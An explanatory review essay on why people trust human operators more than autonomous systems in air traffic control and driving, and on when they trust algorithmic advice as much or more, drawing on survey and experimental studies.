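# Trust in Autonomous Systems and in Human Operators: Familiarity, Perceived Control and Responsibility

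## The question, the terms and how trust is measured

Trust in autonomous systems is people's willingness to depend on machines that carry out a task, and make the decisions it involves, with little or no human intervention. Psychologists and engineers mostly study it by comparing how much people trust the machine with how much they trust the human operator. The difference between the two is the trust gap. The human operator is the person who performs or supervises the same job, such as a driver, pilot, surgeon or air traffic controller.

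Suppose a passenger can choose between two flights through busy airspace, one guided by a human controller and the other by software with the same safety record. Many people would probably still prefer the controller, and the technology's newness cannot fully explain why. Wynns (2024) ran two surveys asking a total of about 2,000 people how safe they would feel in an airliner with a human pilot, an autopilot or, in one survey, both. Wynns concluded that passengers' trust in autopilots remains "elusive" after more than 90 years of their use.

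What produces the preference, if the safety record does not? The question is harder to answer because the preference is not universal. Experiments have found both algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate, and algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

### Trust, confidence and reliance

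By the early 2000s, engineers had seen people trust automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review that supplied one of the field's most cited definitions of trust, Lee and See traced such cases partly to trust that did not match what the machine could do. They also found the research confused, because different authors used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour.

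They resolved this by putting the four in order. Someone's beliefs about a machine, such as that it rarely fails or that its makers built it for this job, shape their attitude towards it. The attitude shapes an intention, which turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude that the machine will help the person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on or getting into the car.

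Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations, defined trust slightly differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) applied this definition to people who moved boxes with a virtual robot in a computer game. Both definitions roughly amount to a willingness to depend on an operator or system when something is at stake, and both distinguish trust from what people then do.

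Confidence is narrower than trust. It is the belief that an operator or system can do the task, so it belongs with the beliefs in Lee and See's chain. A passenger can be confident that software can keep aircraft apart and still be unwilling to fly under its control. Researchers often don't distinguish confidence from trust, though a survey of ground troops about drones measured them separately.

Reliance can also differ from trust. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes rely more on what they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, because they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person. One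 thought AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Eight interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust is a response to another person's good will or commitments, and a machine has neither. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) accept that this may be correct but point out that people talk and act as though they do trust machines. Participants in one experiment found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". This is probably enough to justify using the word "trust" in a study of what people feel and do.

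### Levels of automation

Engineers grade how much of a job a machine does from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the machine does everything. For cars, the standard is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) developed matching levels for air traffic control so that they could ask the British public about both jobs. The table compares three of the levels, with road examples from SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

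| Level | On the road | In air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving. Automatic emergency braking may step in for a moment. | The controller makes every decision and uses software to analyse information. |
| 3 | A "traffic jam chauffeur" drives. The person in the driver's seat must take over on request. | Software directs the aircraft while a controller supervises it. |
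| 5 | The car drives itself everywhere, in all conditions. | Software controls everything and no human intervenes. |

An SAE level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the whole car, so one car can operate at several levels on one trip. The level also describes the role a person is supposed to play, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver by SAE's definition. Driverless taxis that serve only one area count as Level 4.

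The two Level 3 entries appear to involve different amounts of human oversight. On the road, the system handles all the driving and the human stays available in case it can no longer operate, according to *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. Mei and colleagues described an "AI trainee" working under a supervisor, which suggests much more oversight. Comparing studies by level alone could hide this difference. People in the trade do not expect Level 5 soon. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, think software will probably either run a sector (a block of airspace) while a controller supervises and can intervene, or make recommendations that the controller running the sector accepts or rejects.

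### Three explanations for the gap

The first candidate explanation for the gap is unfamiliarity. People have grown up around human drivers and pilots but have little experience of autonomous machines. If that is the cause, the gap should shrink as they gain experience. According to Lee and See, it might still persist for a long time because people do not use what they distrust, so they learn little about it and have little chance to start trusting it. The problem is worst with machines that act, since a person can watch an automatic pump controller work only by letting it run the pump. A person can inspect a machine that only displays information without relying on it.

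A second possible explanation is perceived control, the belief that a human can steer or stop the system. If people are bothered by the lack of human control, the gap in trust should shrink when a human can intervene, even if nobody learns anything new about the system.

Or people may be unable to see who would answer for a failure, in which case the gap should shrink when someone can be held to account. Responsibility here means having to answer for a harm, blame is moral criticism for it, and liability is the legal duty to pay for it. The three can fall on different parties. An early hint that responsibility matters came from a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller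 ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust in their partner was more strongly related to whether they delegated when they thought the partner was a machine. One reading is that people feel solely responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, but feel they share responsibility with a colleague. That explanation came after the results, and the experiment did not test it.

Studies of familiarity often mix experience with AI or automation in general, experience with the task, and experience with the particular system, which may affect trust differently. In a 1996 study by Riley, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and Lee and See attributed this to the pilots' familiarity with automation. The laboratory task was artificial and had no direct connection to a real system, so the pilots' relevant experience was with automation in general. The pilots presumably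 also differed from the students in many other ways. Familiarity with the task can have the opposite effect. When a car's navigation aid made errors, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar city, apparently because they were more confident of finding the way themselves.

Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, uses familiarity to mean experience with the particular system. Such experience does not always raise trust either. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, found that their present tools are not dependable in all circumstances, but that the work is safe anyway because controllers recognise when a tool is going wrong and know how to work around it. Experience has therefore taught them when to be suspicious. Experience should close the gap only where the machine turns out to be better than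 people feared.

Control can mean a person's own control or an operator's. A driver who can grab the wheel has personal control. An airline passenger has none, whether a person or a program is directing the traffic, so a wish for personal control cannot explain why passengers would prefer a human controller. The belief that a trained person could step in might explain it. When a survey question refers only to "a human" being in control, researchers cannot tell which kind of control respondents have in mind.

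Control is also hard to separate from responsibility. Adding a human supervisor gives passengers both someone who can stop the software and someone to hold accountable, so either could explain a rise in trust. A cleaner test would change only one, for instance by making the manufacturer pay for every accident without giving anyone a way to stop the vehicle.

### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust is a rating. Mei and colleagues asked "how much do you trust the operator?" and took answers from 1 to 10. Other researchers write scenarios. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people each read two short descriptions, one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence, in which either an AI decided alone or a human made the final decision with an AI's help. They adopted Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude because it let them ask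 about hypothetical situations, but this meant that participants faced no consequences from the decisions they read about.

Everett and colleagues list longer questionnaires, with 3 to 40 items, and many of the items are not about willingness to depend on anything. One three-item scale includes "I am confident in the AI assistant", which sounds at least as much like confidence as trust. Another questionnaire counts "I have already used similar systems" towards its trust score, and another includes an item on whether the user feels in control. When researchers use such scales to report that familiar users, or users with more control, trust the machine more, the finding is partly circular because the trust score already includes familiarity or control.

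Ratings also depend on how the question is framed. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination by AI and human decision-makers. Respondents saw AI as less of a problem when the survey first drew their attention to human failings.

A choice between operators, or a decision to delegate, is closer to behaviour. It forces people to rank the two but doesn't show how strong their preference is or the reason for it, which might be price, convenience or embarrassment, as with the eight students. The choice also depends on whom it is for. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves.

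Studies of advice usually have a participant answer a question, see what the AI or human adviser says, and answer again. They measure reliance as the shift between the two answers. The first answer is needed because someone who sees the advice straight away and agrees with it might have said the same thing unaided. The shift does not show whether following the advice was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that also took account of whether the AI was right. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and a plain count of agreements does not show either. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so they are a poor guide to what surgeons or controllers would do.

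Self-reported trust and behaviour can lead to different conclusions about whether people trust automated systems or humans more. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their minds about equally in response to either. Lee and See report that participants in work by Dzindolet and colleagues said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to disregard them. The short three-item scale predicts whether people intend to rely on a system, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, but people may not act on that intention.

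### When a trust gap is a mistake

People who trust a human operator more than a machine may be right, because the human may be the better operator. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Trust ratings alone cannot show which of these a survey has found, because the answer also depends on how well the machine performs. Mei and colleagues' respondents also rated the AI less capable than the human at both jobs. Their lower trust in the AI is consistent with that belief, but whether the belief is true remains open.

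Researchers can sometimes tell whether such a gap is an error. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, as Lee and See describe it, the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour, so it did exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. This gap was an error, but one of confidence, and it favoured the participants themselves rather than human operators in general.

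Equal average safety records do not always settle which operator to prefer, however. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield watched in two British operations rooms trusted their tools more in some situations than in others. They had learned, from experience and from colleagues, which unusual cases called for double-checking a tool, and when in doubt they compared it with the others. Two operators can have the same record over a year but fail in quite different conditions, so a person who knew where the software was weak could reasonably prefer the controller on a particular day. A passenger could also want a controller because they think somebody ought to answer for a collision, which is consistent with accepting that the records match, since a safety record does not measure accountability.

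## Air traffic control and driving: how large the trust gap is

On a scale from 1 to 10, people in the UK trust a human air traffic controller about 2.5 points more than they trust AI, and a human driver about 1.8 points more. Mei and colleagues asked the same people about both jobs. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but they are harder to interpret, partly because the human and the AI had different roles in the scenarios, and partly because a high opinion of the human can widen a gap as well as distrust of the machine.

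### What respondents read and rated

Mei and colleagues recruited UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 used a convenience sample (whoever signed up) of 301 people. Study 2 used a sample of 988 people that matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Funding came mainly from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, a major British provider of air traffic control. NATS also employs one of the authors and has an interest in automation, but a finding that the public distrusts AI does not obviously serve that interest.

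The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three descriptions of how a human and an AI might share the work. The AI was a tool (Level 0), a supervised trainee (Level 3) or a manager (Level 5). Each respondent considered their assigned description for both jobs and answered a question checking that they understood who was in control.

They then rated the human and the AI separately on trust, blame after a failure, and how much they would still trust each one once the problem was over. In Study 1, they also answered questions about the operators' qualities and the two jobs.

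Mei and colleagues summarised the ratings with a regression that starts from an estimated rating for the human in the tool version, then adds one adjustment if the operator is the AI and another if the respondent read the trainee or manager version. For example, estimated trust in an AI manager in driving is 7.7 − 1.8 − 0.32, or about 5.6. The table shows the estimates for the tool version.

| Rating out of 10 | Air traffic control, study 1 | Air traffic control, study 2 | Driving, study 1 | Driving, study 2 |
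|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the human | 8.6 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Trust in the AI | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Trust gap | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Trust in the human after the failure | 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trust in the AI after the failure | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The two gaps in study 2 have standard errors of only 0.08 and 0.09, so the estimates would vary little from sample to sample. Trust in the human was also higher in all 20 demographic groups large enough to analyse.

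### Unequal roles

Respondents compared two members of a team rather than a human and a machine doing the same job. In the tool version, a low rating for the AI might only mean that the respondent would not want analysis software to direct aircraft, which the description did not propose. In the manager version, the human had nothing to do, and it is unclear whom respondents were rating, perhaps controllers or drivers in general. The figure of 2.5 is an average across these different versions.

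For driving, at least, there is evidence that people trust an autonomous system less than a human in the same role. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2024), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, had people judge simulated road accidents in which either a human or an autonomous system was driving. In five of the six scenarios, participants trusted the autonomous vehicle less than the human driver and blamed it more. All six scenarios involved accidents, so they provide little evidence about how much people would trust a vehicle that had not crashed.

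### Why the gap is wider in air traffic control

The trust gap is wider in air traffic control than in driving, by 0.7 points in study 2 and 0.6 in study 1. It is wider because people trusted human controllers much more than human drivers, by 1.1 points in study 2 and 0.8 in study 1. They also trusted the AI slightly more in air traffic control, by 0.4 points in study 2 and 0.2 in study 1, which partly offset the difference. A good explanation of the wider gap therefore has to account for people's high trust in controllers.

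Familiarity with the task does not seem to explain why the trust gaps for air traffic control and driving differ. Respondents in study 1 rated their familiarity with driving at an average of 4.6 out of 10 and their familiarity with air traffic control only 0.19 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The familiarity measure is suspect, though. Some 65% of the same respondents said they drove very frequently, so 4.6 is a strangely low score for driving, and few of them can have spent much time in a control room. Perhaps they had just read about AI doing both jobs and took the question to be about that. Reported familiarity does not seem to explain the difference, but actual experience of the task still might. Knowing a job well might even narrow the gap by lowering trust in the humans who do it, since most people have met bad drivers but few have met a bad controller.

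Respondents rated their awareness of AI at 5.7 in driving and 3.0 in air traffic control, and the trust gap was wider in air traffic control. But if low awareness reduced trust in the AI, respondents should have trusted it less in air traffic control than in driving, and they trusted it slightly more. Unfamiliarity might still contribute to the gap in both jobs, and comparing the two cannot rule that out.

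Mei and colleagues also did not test whether the gap narrows as people fly or drive more. Both frequent and infrequent flyers trusted the human more, but the most informative groups were too small to analyse. In study 2, only 16 people never drove and only 12 flew very frequently. Wynns (2024), in *From Fear to Trust*, ran two online studies with 2,431 people in total and found that experience of air travel made no difference to passengers' unease about autopilots. This is weak evidence about familiarity with the system itself, because flying as a passenger is not the same as seeing an autopilot work.

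Public awareness of AI in air traffic control has probably grown since Mei and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using an AI planning tool called SMART around Washington in September 2026. It had expanded the system nationwide by 11 November (Broderick, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, 2026). SMART predicts congestion and suggests schedule changes. It cannot take control of an aircraft, and FAA staff review every recommendation (General Aviation News, *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool*, 2026), so it is much closer to the tool version than to the manager version. Repeating the survey in the United States now could show whether greater awareness goes with a narrower gap. The gap might not be narrower, since *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*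 (Rose, 2026) describes rising public anxiety about AI during the same period.

### Stakes or expertise?

Mei and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion is stronger in air traffic control than in driving because the stakes and the uncertainty are higher. Respondents did see the stakes as higher, rating the severity of the worst outcome at 9.3 for air traffic control and 7.8 for driving.

The evidence on uncertainty is less convincing. Respondents rated how likely it was that past data could predict future events once AI was fully deployed, and how easy it would be to list every situation an operator might face. Air traffic control scored about 0.3 points higher than driving on both. Mei and colleagues treat this as greater uncertainty, but as the questions are worded, a higher score should mean that the job is more predictable. Unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, respondents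 saw air traffic control as slightly less uncertain than driving.

The stakes explanation also fits poorly with the AI's own scores. If people become warier of machines when more could go wrong, they should have trusted the AI less in air traffic control than in driving, but they did not. The margin of safety that respondents demanded from AI before they would travel with it was also only about three percentage points higher in air traffic control. However, the data cannot rule out that people trust everything about aviation more because flying is safe, and that this hides the extra wariness of AI that the stakes explanation predicts.

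Other evidence does suggest that stakes matter. Wynns found that passengers were most averse to autopilots in poor visibility and during night landings, where autopilots have proven safety advantages but passengers presumably feel most at risk. This comparison is between situations on a flight, so it avoids many of the differences between controllers and drivers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a US survey in which 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people still preferred humans to make consequential decisions. However, the survey contrasts using AI with letting it decide, so it doesn't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of who is in control.

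Expertise fits the pattern better because it predicts higher trust in the human. Respondents in Study 1 thought it took 1.9 years of experience to become a proficient driver and 4.2 years to become a proficient controller. Controllers do go through strict selection and years of training, while most people can learn to drive in a few months. The British controllers in Procter and Rouncefield's study also treated qualifications as a reason for trust. They worked more cautiously with colleagues they did not know well, but relied on the training and validation that everyone had passed. Controllers must validate on a particular sector before they can control it, and must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay validated. Passengers may not know these rules but probably assume that something like them exists, and they may not assume the same about software.

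Expertise is therefore the most plausible explanation for why the trust gap is wider in air traffic control than in driving, but the evidence is weak. The study compares only two jobs, which also differ in stakes, media attention and much else, and any of these differences could be responsible. Mei and colleagues could have checked whether respondents who expected more expertise from controllers also trusted them more, but reported no such analysis. The question about expertise also had only 427 usable answers out of a possible 602.

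### Capability, honesty and cooperativeness

Respondents in Study 1 also rated each operator on five qualities. Among these, Mei and colleagues define capability as managing the task safely and efficiently in all conditions, and robustness as making few errors when something unforeseen happens. Honesty means reporting decisions correctly without deceiving anyone or withholding information. Cooperativeness means working with others towards shared goals.

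| Quality | Human controller | AI in air traffic control | Human driver | AI in driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 8.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Robustness | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Honesty | 8.3 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Predictability | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Cooperativeness | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

The capability ratings, which measure confidence, show the same pattern as the trust ratings. Respondents thought the AI slightly more capable in air traffic control than in driving, but they thought controllers much more capable than drivers.

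People may have had reasons to trust the human more than the AI besides thinking the AI less capable. In study 1, they rated the human 3.0 points higher on trust in air traffic control and 2.4 points higher in driving, but only 1.7 and 1.3 points higher on capability. The comparison is rough because a point on one scale may not be equivalent to a point on the other.

Honesty could be one of those reasons, because respondents rated the human ahead on honesty by about as much as on capability. This is surprising because software that directs aircraft has no obvious motive to lie. Respondents may have doubted that it would explain its decisions accurately, which would matter if people later needed to know why two aircraft came too close. That is a guess, because the researchers did not ask why people gave these ratings or test which qualities best predicted trust.

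The AI scored higher than humans in some comparisons. Respondents rated it 0.8 points more cooperative than human drivers, perhaps because they were thinking of aggressive driving. Its small lead over controllers in cooperativeness and its lead over drivers in predictability were not statistically significant.

### Blame and trust after a failure

On average, respondents in study 2 blamed the AI more than the human, by 0.54 points in air traffic control and 0.70 in driving. In study 1 the difference was 1.1 points in both jobs. These averages include cases where the human was supervising an AI trainee, and in those cases respondents blamed the human more.

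The failures differed between the versions. In the tool version, the AI miscalculated and the human made a bad decision as a result. In the trainee version, the AI made the bad decision and the human failed to intervene. In the manager version, the AI erred alone. The AI made the first mistake every time, and in two of the versions a human could have caught it. Yet respondents blamed the human more only in the trainee version, possibly because a supervisor's main job is to catch mistakes, whereas someone using a tool can reasonably expect it to calculate correctly. In studies of crashes where a driver and a car shared control, people also often blamed the human more.

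In study 2, trust in both the human and the AI fell after the failure. In air traffic control, it fell by 1.5 points for the human (from 8.8 to 7.3) and 1.3 for the AI (from 6.3 to 5.0). In driving, it fell by 1.0 point for the human (from 7.7 to 6.7) and 1.2 for the AI (from 5.9 to 4.7).

Mei and colleagues contradict themselves about which operator lost more trust. In their results section they report a bigger loss for the human, especially in air traffic control, but in their discussion they report a bigger loss for the AI and attribute it to algorithm aversion. Study 1 supports the results section. Trust in the human fell by 1.3 points in air traffic control and 1.0 in driving, while trust in the AI fell by 0.5 and 0.6. Only the driving figures in study 2 support the discussion. The differences in study 2 are 0.2 points in either direction, and Mei and colleagues report no test of them,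 so the study is weak evidence that people forgive one operator more readily than the other. The AI also started with less trust to lose, and the human had done nothing wrong in the manager version.

Even after the failure, respondents trusted the human more than they had trusted the AI before it. This result is more robust and holds for both jobs in both studies. In study 2, human controllers scored 7.3 after the failure, while the AI had scored 6.3 before it.

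### Whether a human in charge raises trust

The regression cannot show whether people trusted the AI more when a human operator supervised it. For each version, it applies the same adjustment to the human and the AI, so the gap it estimates is the same in all three. Mei and colleagues report that people trusted the human more than the AI in every version.

The adjustments are also inconsistent, and small compared with the gaps of 1.8 and 2.5. In driving, overall trust was 0.27 points higher with a supervised trainee than with an AI manager, as perceived control would predict. In air traffic control, it was 0.12 points lower. But respondents rated each operator separately, not the arrangement as a whole. Someone could trust the AI no more with a controller watching it and still be much happier to board the plane.

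Public acceptance of AI in air traffic control may depend on human supervision. In a NATS (2025) survey, 50% of the UK public approved of using AI in air traffic and route management, but NATS's *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* reports that 76% were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control without human oversight. The wording of the two questions also differs in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

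Wynns ran a more direct test with 1,208 people. Passengers felt safer after reading a description of pilots and autopilots working as a team, and Wynns used a statistical analysis to attribute the gain to their seeing pilots as active rather than passive supervisors. The perceived control was therefore the pilot's rather than the passengers' own. The description also taught passengers about how pilots use autopilots, so better knowledge of the system could explain some of the gain.

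## Advice in X-ray reading, convoy routing and threat identification: when the machine is trusted as much or more

The trust gap that Mei and colleagues measured in air traffic control and driving does not appear in every task. People often give an algorithm's advice as much weight as a human's, or more. This may be partly because people taking advice still make the decision themselves, which is a smaller commitment than riding in a driverless car. But people have also preferred an algorithm when choosing it meant handing over the decision.

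### Losing confidence after an error

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three, participants played an admissions officer and used details from real MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's, which were their own in four experiments and a stranger's in the other.

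In four of the experiments, before people chose, the researchers showed some of them how the model's predictions compared with the right answers, some how the human's did, some both and some neither.

The model was more accurate in every experiment. Human predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's when they were about students and 90–97% more when they were about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human, although the difference for that group was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment.

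Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it more than seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments.

Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when participants actually got about 2. Disappointment alone therefore doesn't explain why people lost more confidence in the model than in themselves.

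These results are a problem for the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, because experience with the particular system made people less willing to use it, although it was the better forecaster. That experience lasted only 10 or 15 predictions and consisted of watching errors. Learning about an algorithm in other ways may have a different effect. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

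Seeing the model err also made people less willing to rely on it when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, over which they had no control, so personal control cannot fully explain the results either. Participants could not adjust the model's predictions, a restriction that later experiments relaxed.

### Preferring the algorithm's advice

Later authors often cited Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in those studies who had not seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues then tested how people respond to an algorithm when they know nothing about its record.

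Their method was to give everyone the same advice and change only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then learned that either an algorithm or a group of other people had put it at 163 pounds, and guessed again. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

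People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163, a weight of 0.45 means moving 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, to 152. A weight of 0.30 means moving to 149.

The pattern was the same when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people) and when 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

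Another experiment reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues with 403 people, who chose whose estimate would set their bonus before seeing any results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. A wish for personal control could explain the difference, but so could overconfidence, since people also rated their own estimates as more reliable than a stranger's. Either way, most people gave up control to the algorithm, though at most one dollar was at stake.

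Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, most of them used to forecasting at work. The tasks included predicting whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. Familiarity with the task seems to have made the professionals less open to advice in general, not just to advice from algorithms. The two groups also differed in other ways, as 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

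In most of these experiments, the human alternative was a person with no special skill, so Logg and colleagues' results do not show that people would prefer an algorithm to an expert. Passengers compare air traffic software with a trained controller.

### X-rays: which human is the alternative?

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues varied the human's expertise. Participants in their online experiment did a simulated medical X-ray task with support supposedly from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and rated their reliability in the same order. People can therefore trust the same AI more or less than a human, depending on the human's expertise.

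Beliefs about competence explain much better than unfamiliarity, lack of control or lack of responsibility why people would trust an AI more than a novice. Novice advisers are at least as familiar as AI ones and at least as able to answer for a mistake. The competence explanation also fits the survey of air traffic control and driving, where the gap in trust was wider for the job that respondents thought took longer to learn.

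Rieger and colleagues also tested the idea that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. Some psychologists attribute this harshness to a "perfect automation schema". *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes this schema as an unrealistic expectation that algorithms will be perfect, which makes any error look like a fundamental fault. In the X-ray task, the support was first perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust fell and then recovered, and participants forgave the AI as readily as they forgave either human.

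This conflicts with what Dietvorst and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the X-ray participants saw the support become perfect again, while the people forecasting student success never saw the model stop making errors. The tasks and measures also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

In another pair of X-ray experiments, people agreed with AI and human advice almost equally often but took longer to respond to the AI's. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, analysed data from 46 people in each experiment, all recruited online. Participants looked at X-rays of limbs and decided whether to accept advice about whether a bone was broken. In the first experiment, they responded 90 milliseconds more slowly to advice from an AI than to advice from "other participants". In the second, they responded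 47 milliseconds more slowly to the AI than to "trained radiologists". Agreement differed only in the second experiment, where people accepted correct advice that a bone was not broken 92% of the time when it came from radiologists and 88% when it came from the AI.

Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. They concluded that people set a slightly higher threshold for AI advice, meaning they were more cautious about it but did not think it less informative. The evidence is fairly good in the first experiment, where the estimated probability of a higher threshold was between 82% and 99% depending on the type of response, but weaker in the second, where it ranged from 31% to 83%. The researchers had also expected more aversion when the humans were radiologists, but the delay was shorter. If these experiments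 show a trust gap at all, it is very small.

### Convoys and drone strikes

People sometimes have to choose between conflicting advice from a human and a machine. In 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course, and their automated warning systems directed one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The pilot directed to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

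Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, cite this accident as a reason to study such conflicts. They asked 126 students to pick the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bombings and enemy territory pointed to one route, while an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not statistically significant.

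Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient 0.20), and students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less (−0.23). Both relationships were modest. A student's general tendency to trust predicted trust in either source more strongly.

Pearson and colleagues' study does not establish that danger drives people towards humans, because they did not vary the risk or the workload. They asked about both after the students had chosen, so the officer's briefing could have raised both trust in the officer and the sense of danger. In an earlier convoy experiment by Lyons and Stokes, which did vary the risk, people relied more on the automation when the risk was higher. That experiment had only 40 participants, and Pearson and colleagues question whether the human's advice was consistent across its trials.

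The convoy task is also a poor model of an autonomous system. The map displayed information, and the students had to work out for themselves which route that information supported. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that this was not true automation. They also used different questionnaires for the officer and the map, so the scores cannot show which one the students trusted more.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes a striking case of reliance on a machine in a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight photographs for less than a second each, all with a symbol marking them as ally or enemy. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the participant could change the decision.

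The robot's answers were random, and the researchers had warned participants that its abilities were limited and that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people still changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their first decisions were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%. Boxy robots swayed people almost as much as human-looking ones. Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

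The result shows that high stakes do not always make people reject a machine's advice. But UC Merced's account mentions no human adviser for comparison, so the result is not evidence that people trust a robot more than a person. People who had seen a photograph for under a second might have deferred to anyone who sounded sure. They also never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they had no chance to lose confidence in the robot as people had in the forecasting model.

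### Moral decisions and the lack of a mind

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, offered another explanation for the gap. They found that this aversion arises partly because machines seem to lack a full mind, one that can both think and feel. A machine might seem unfit to decide who should receive a scarce organ, just as a person who had never suffered or cared about anyone might.

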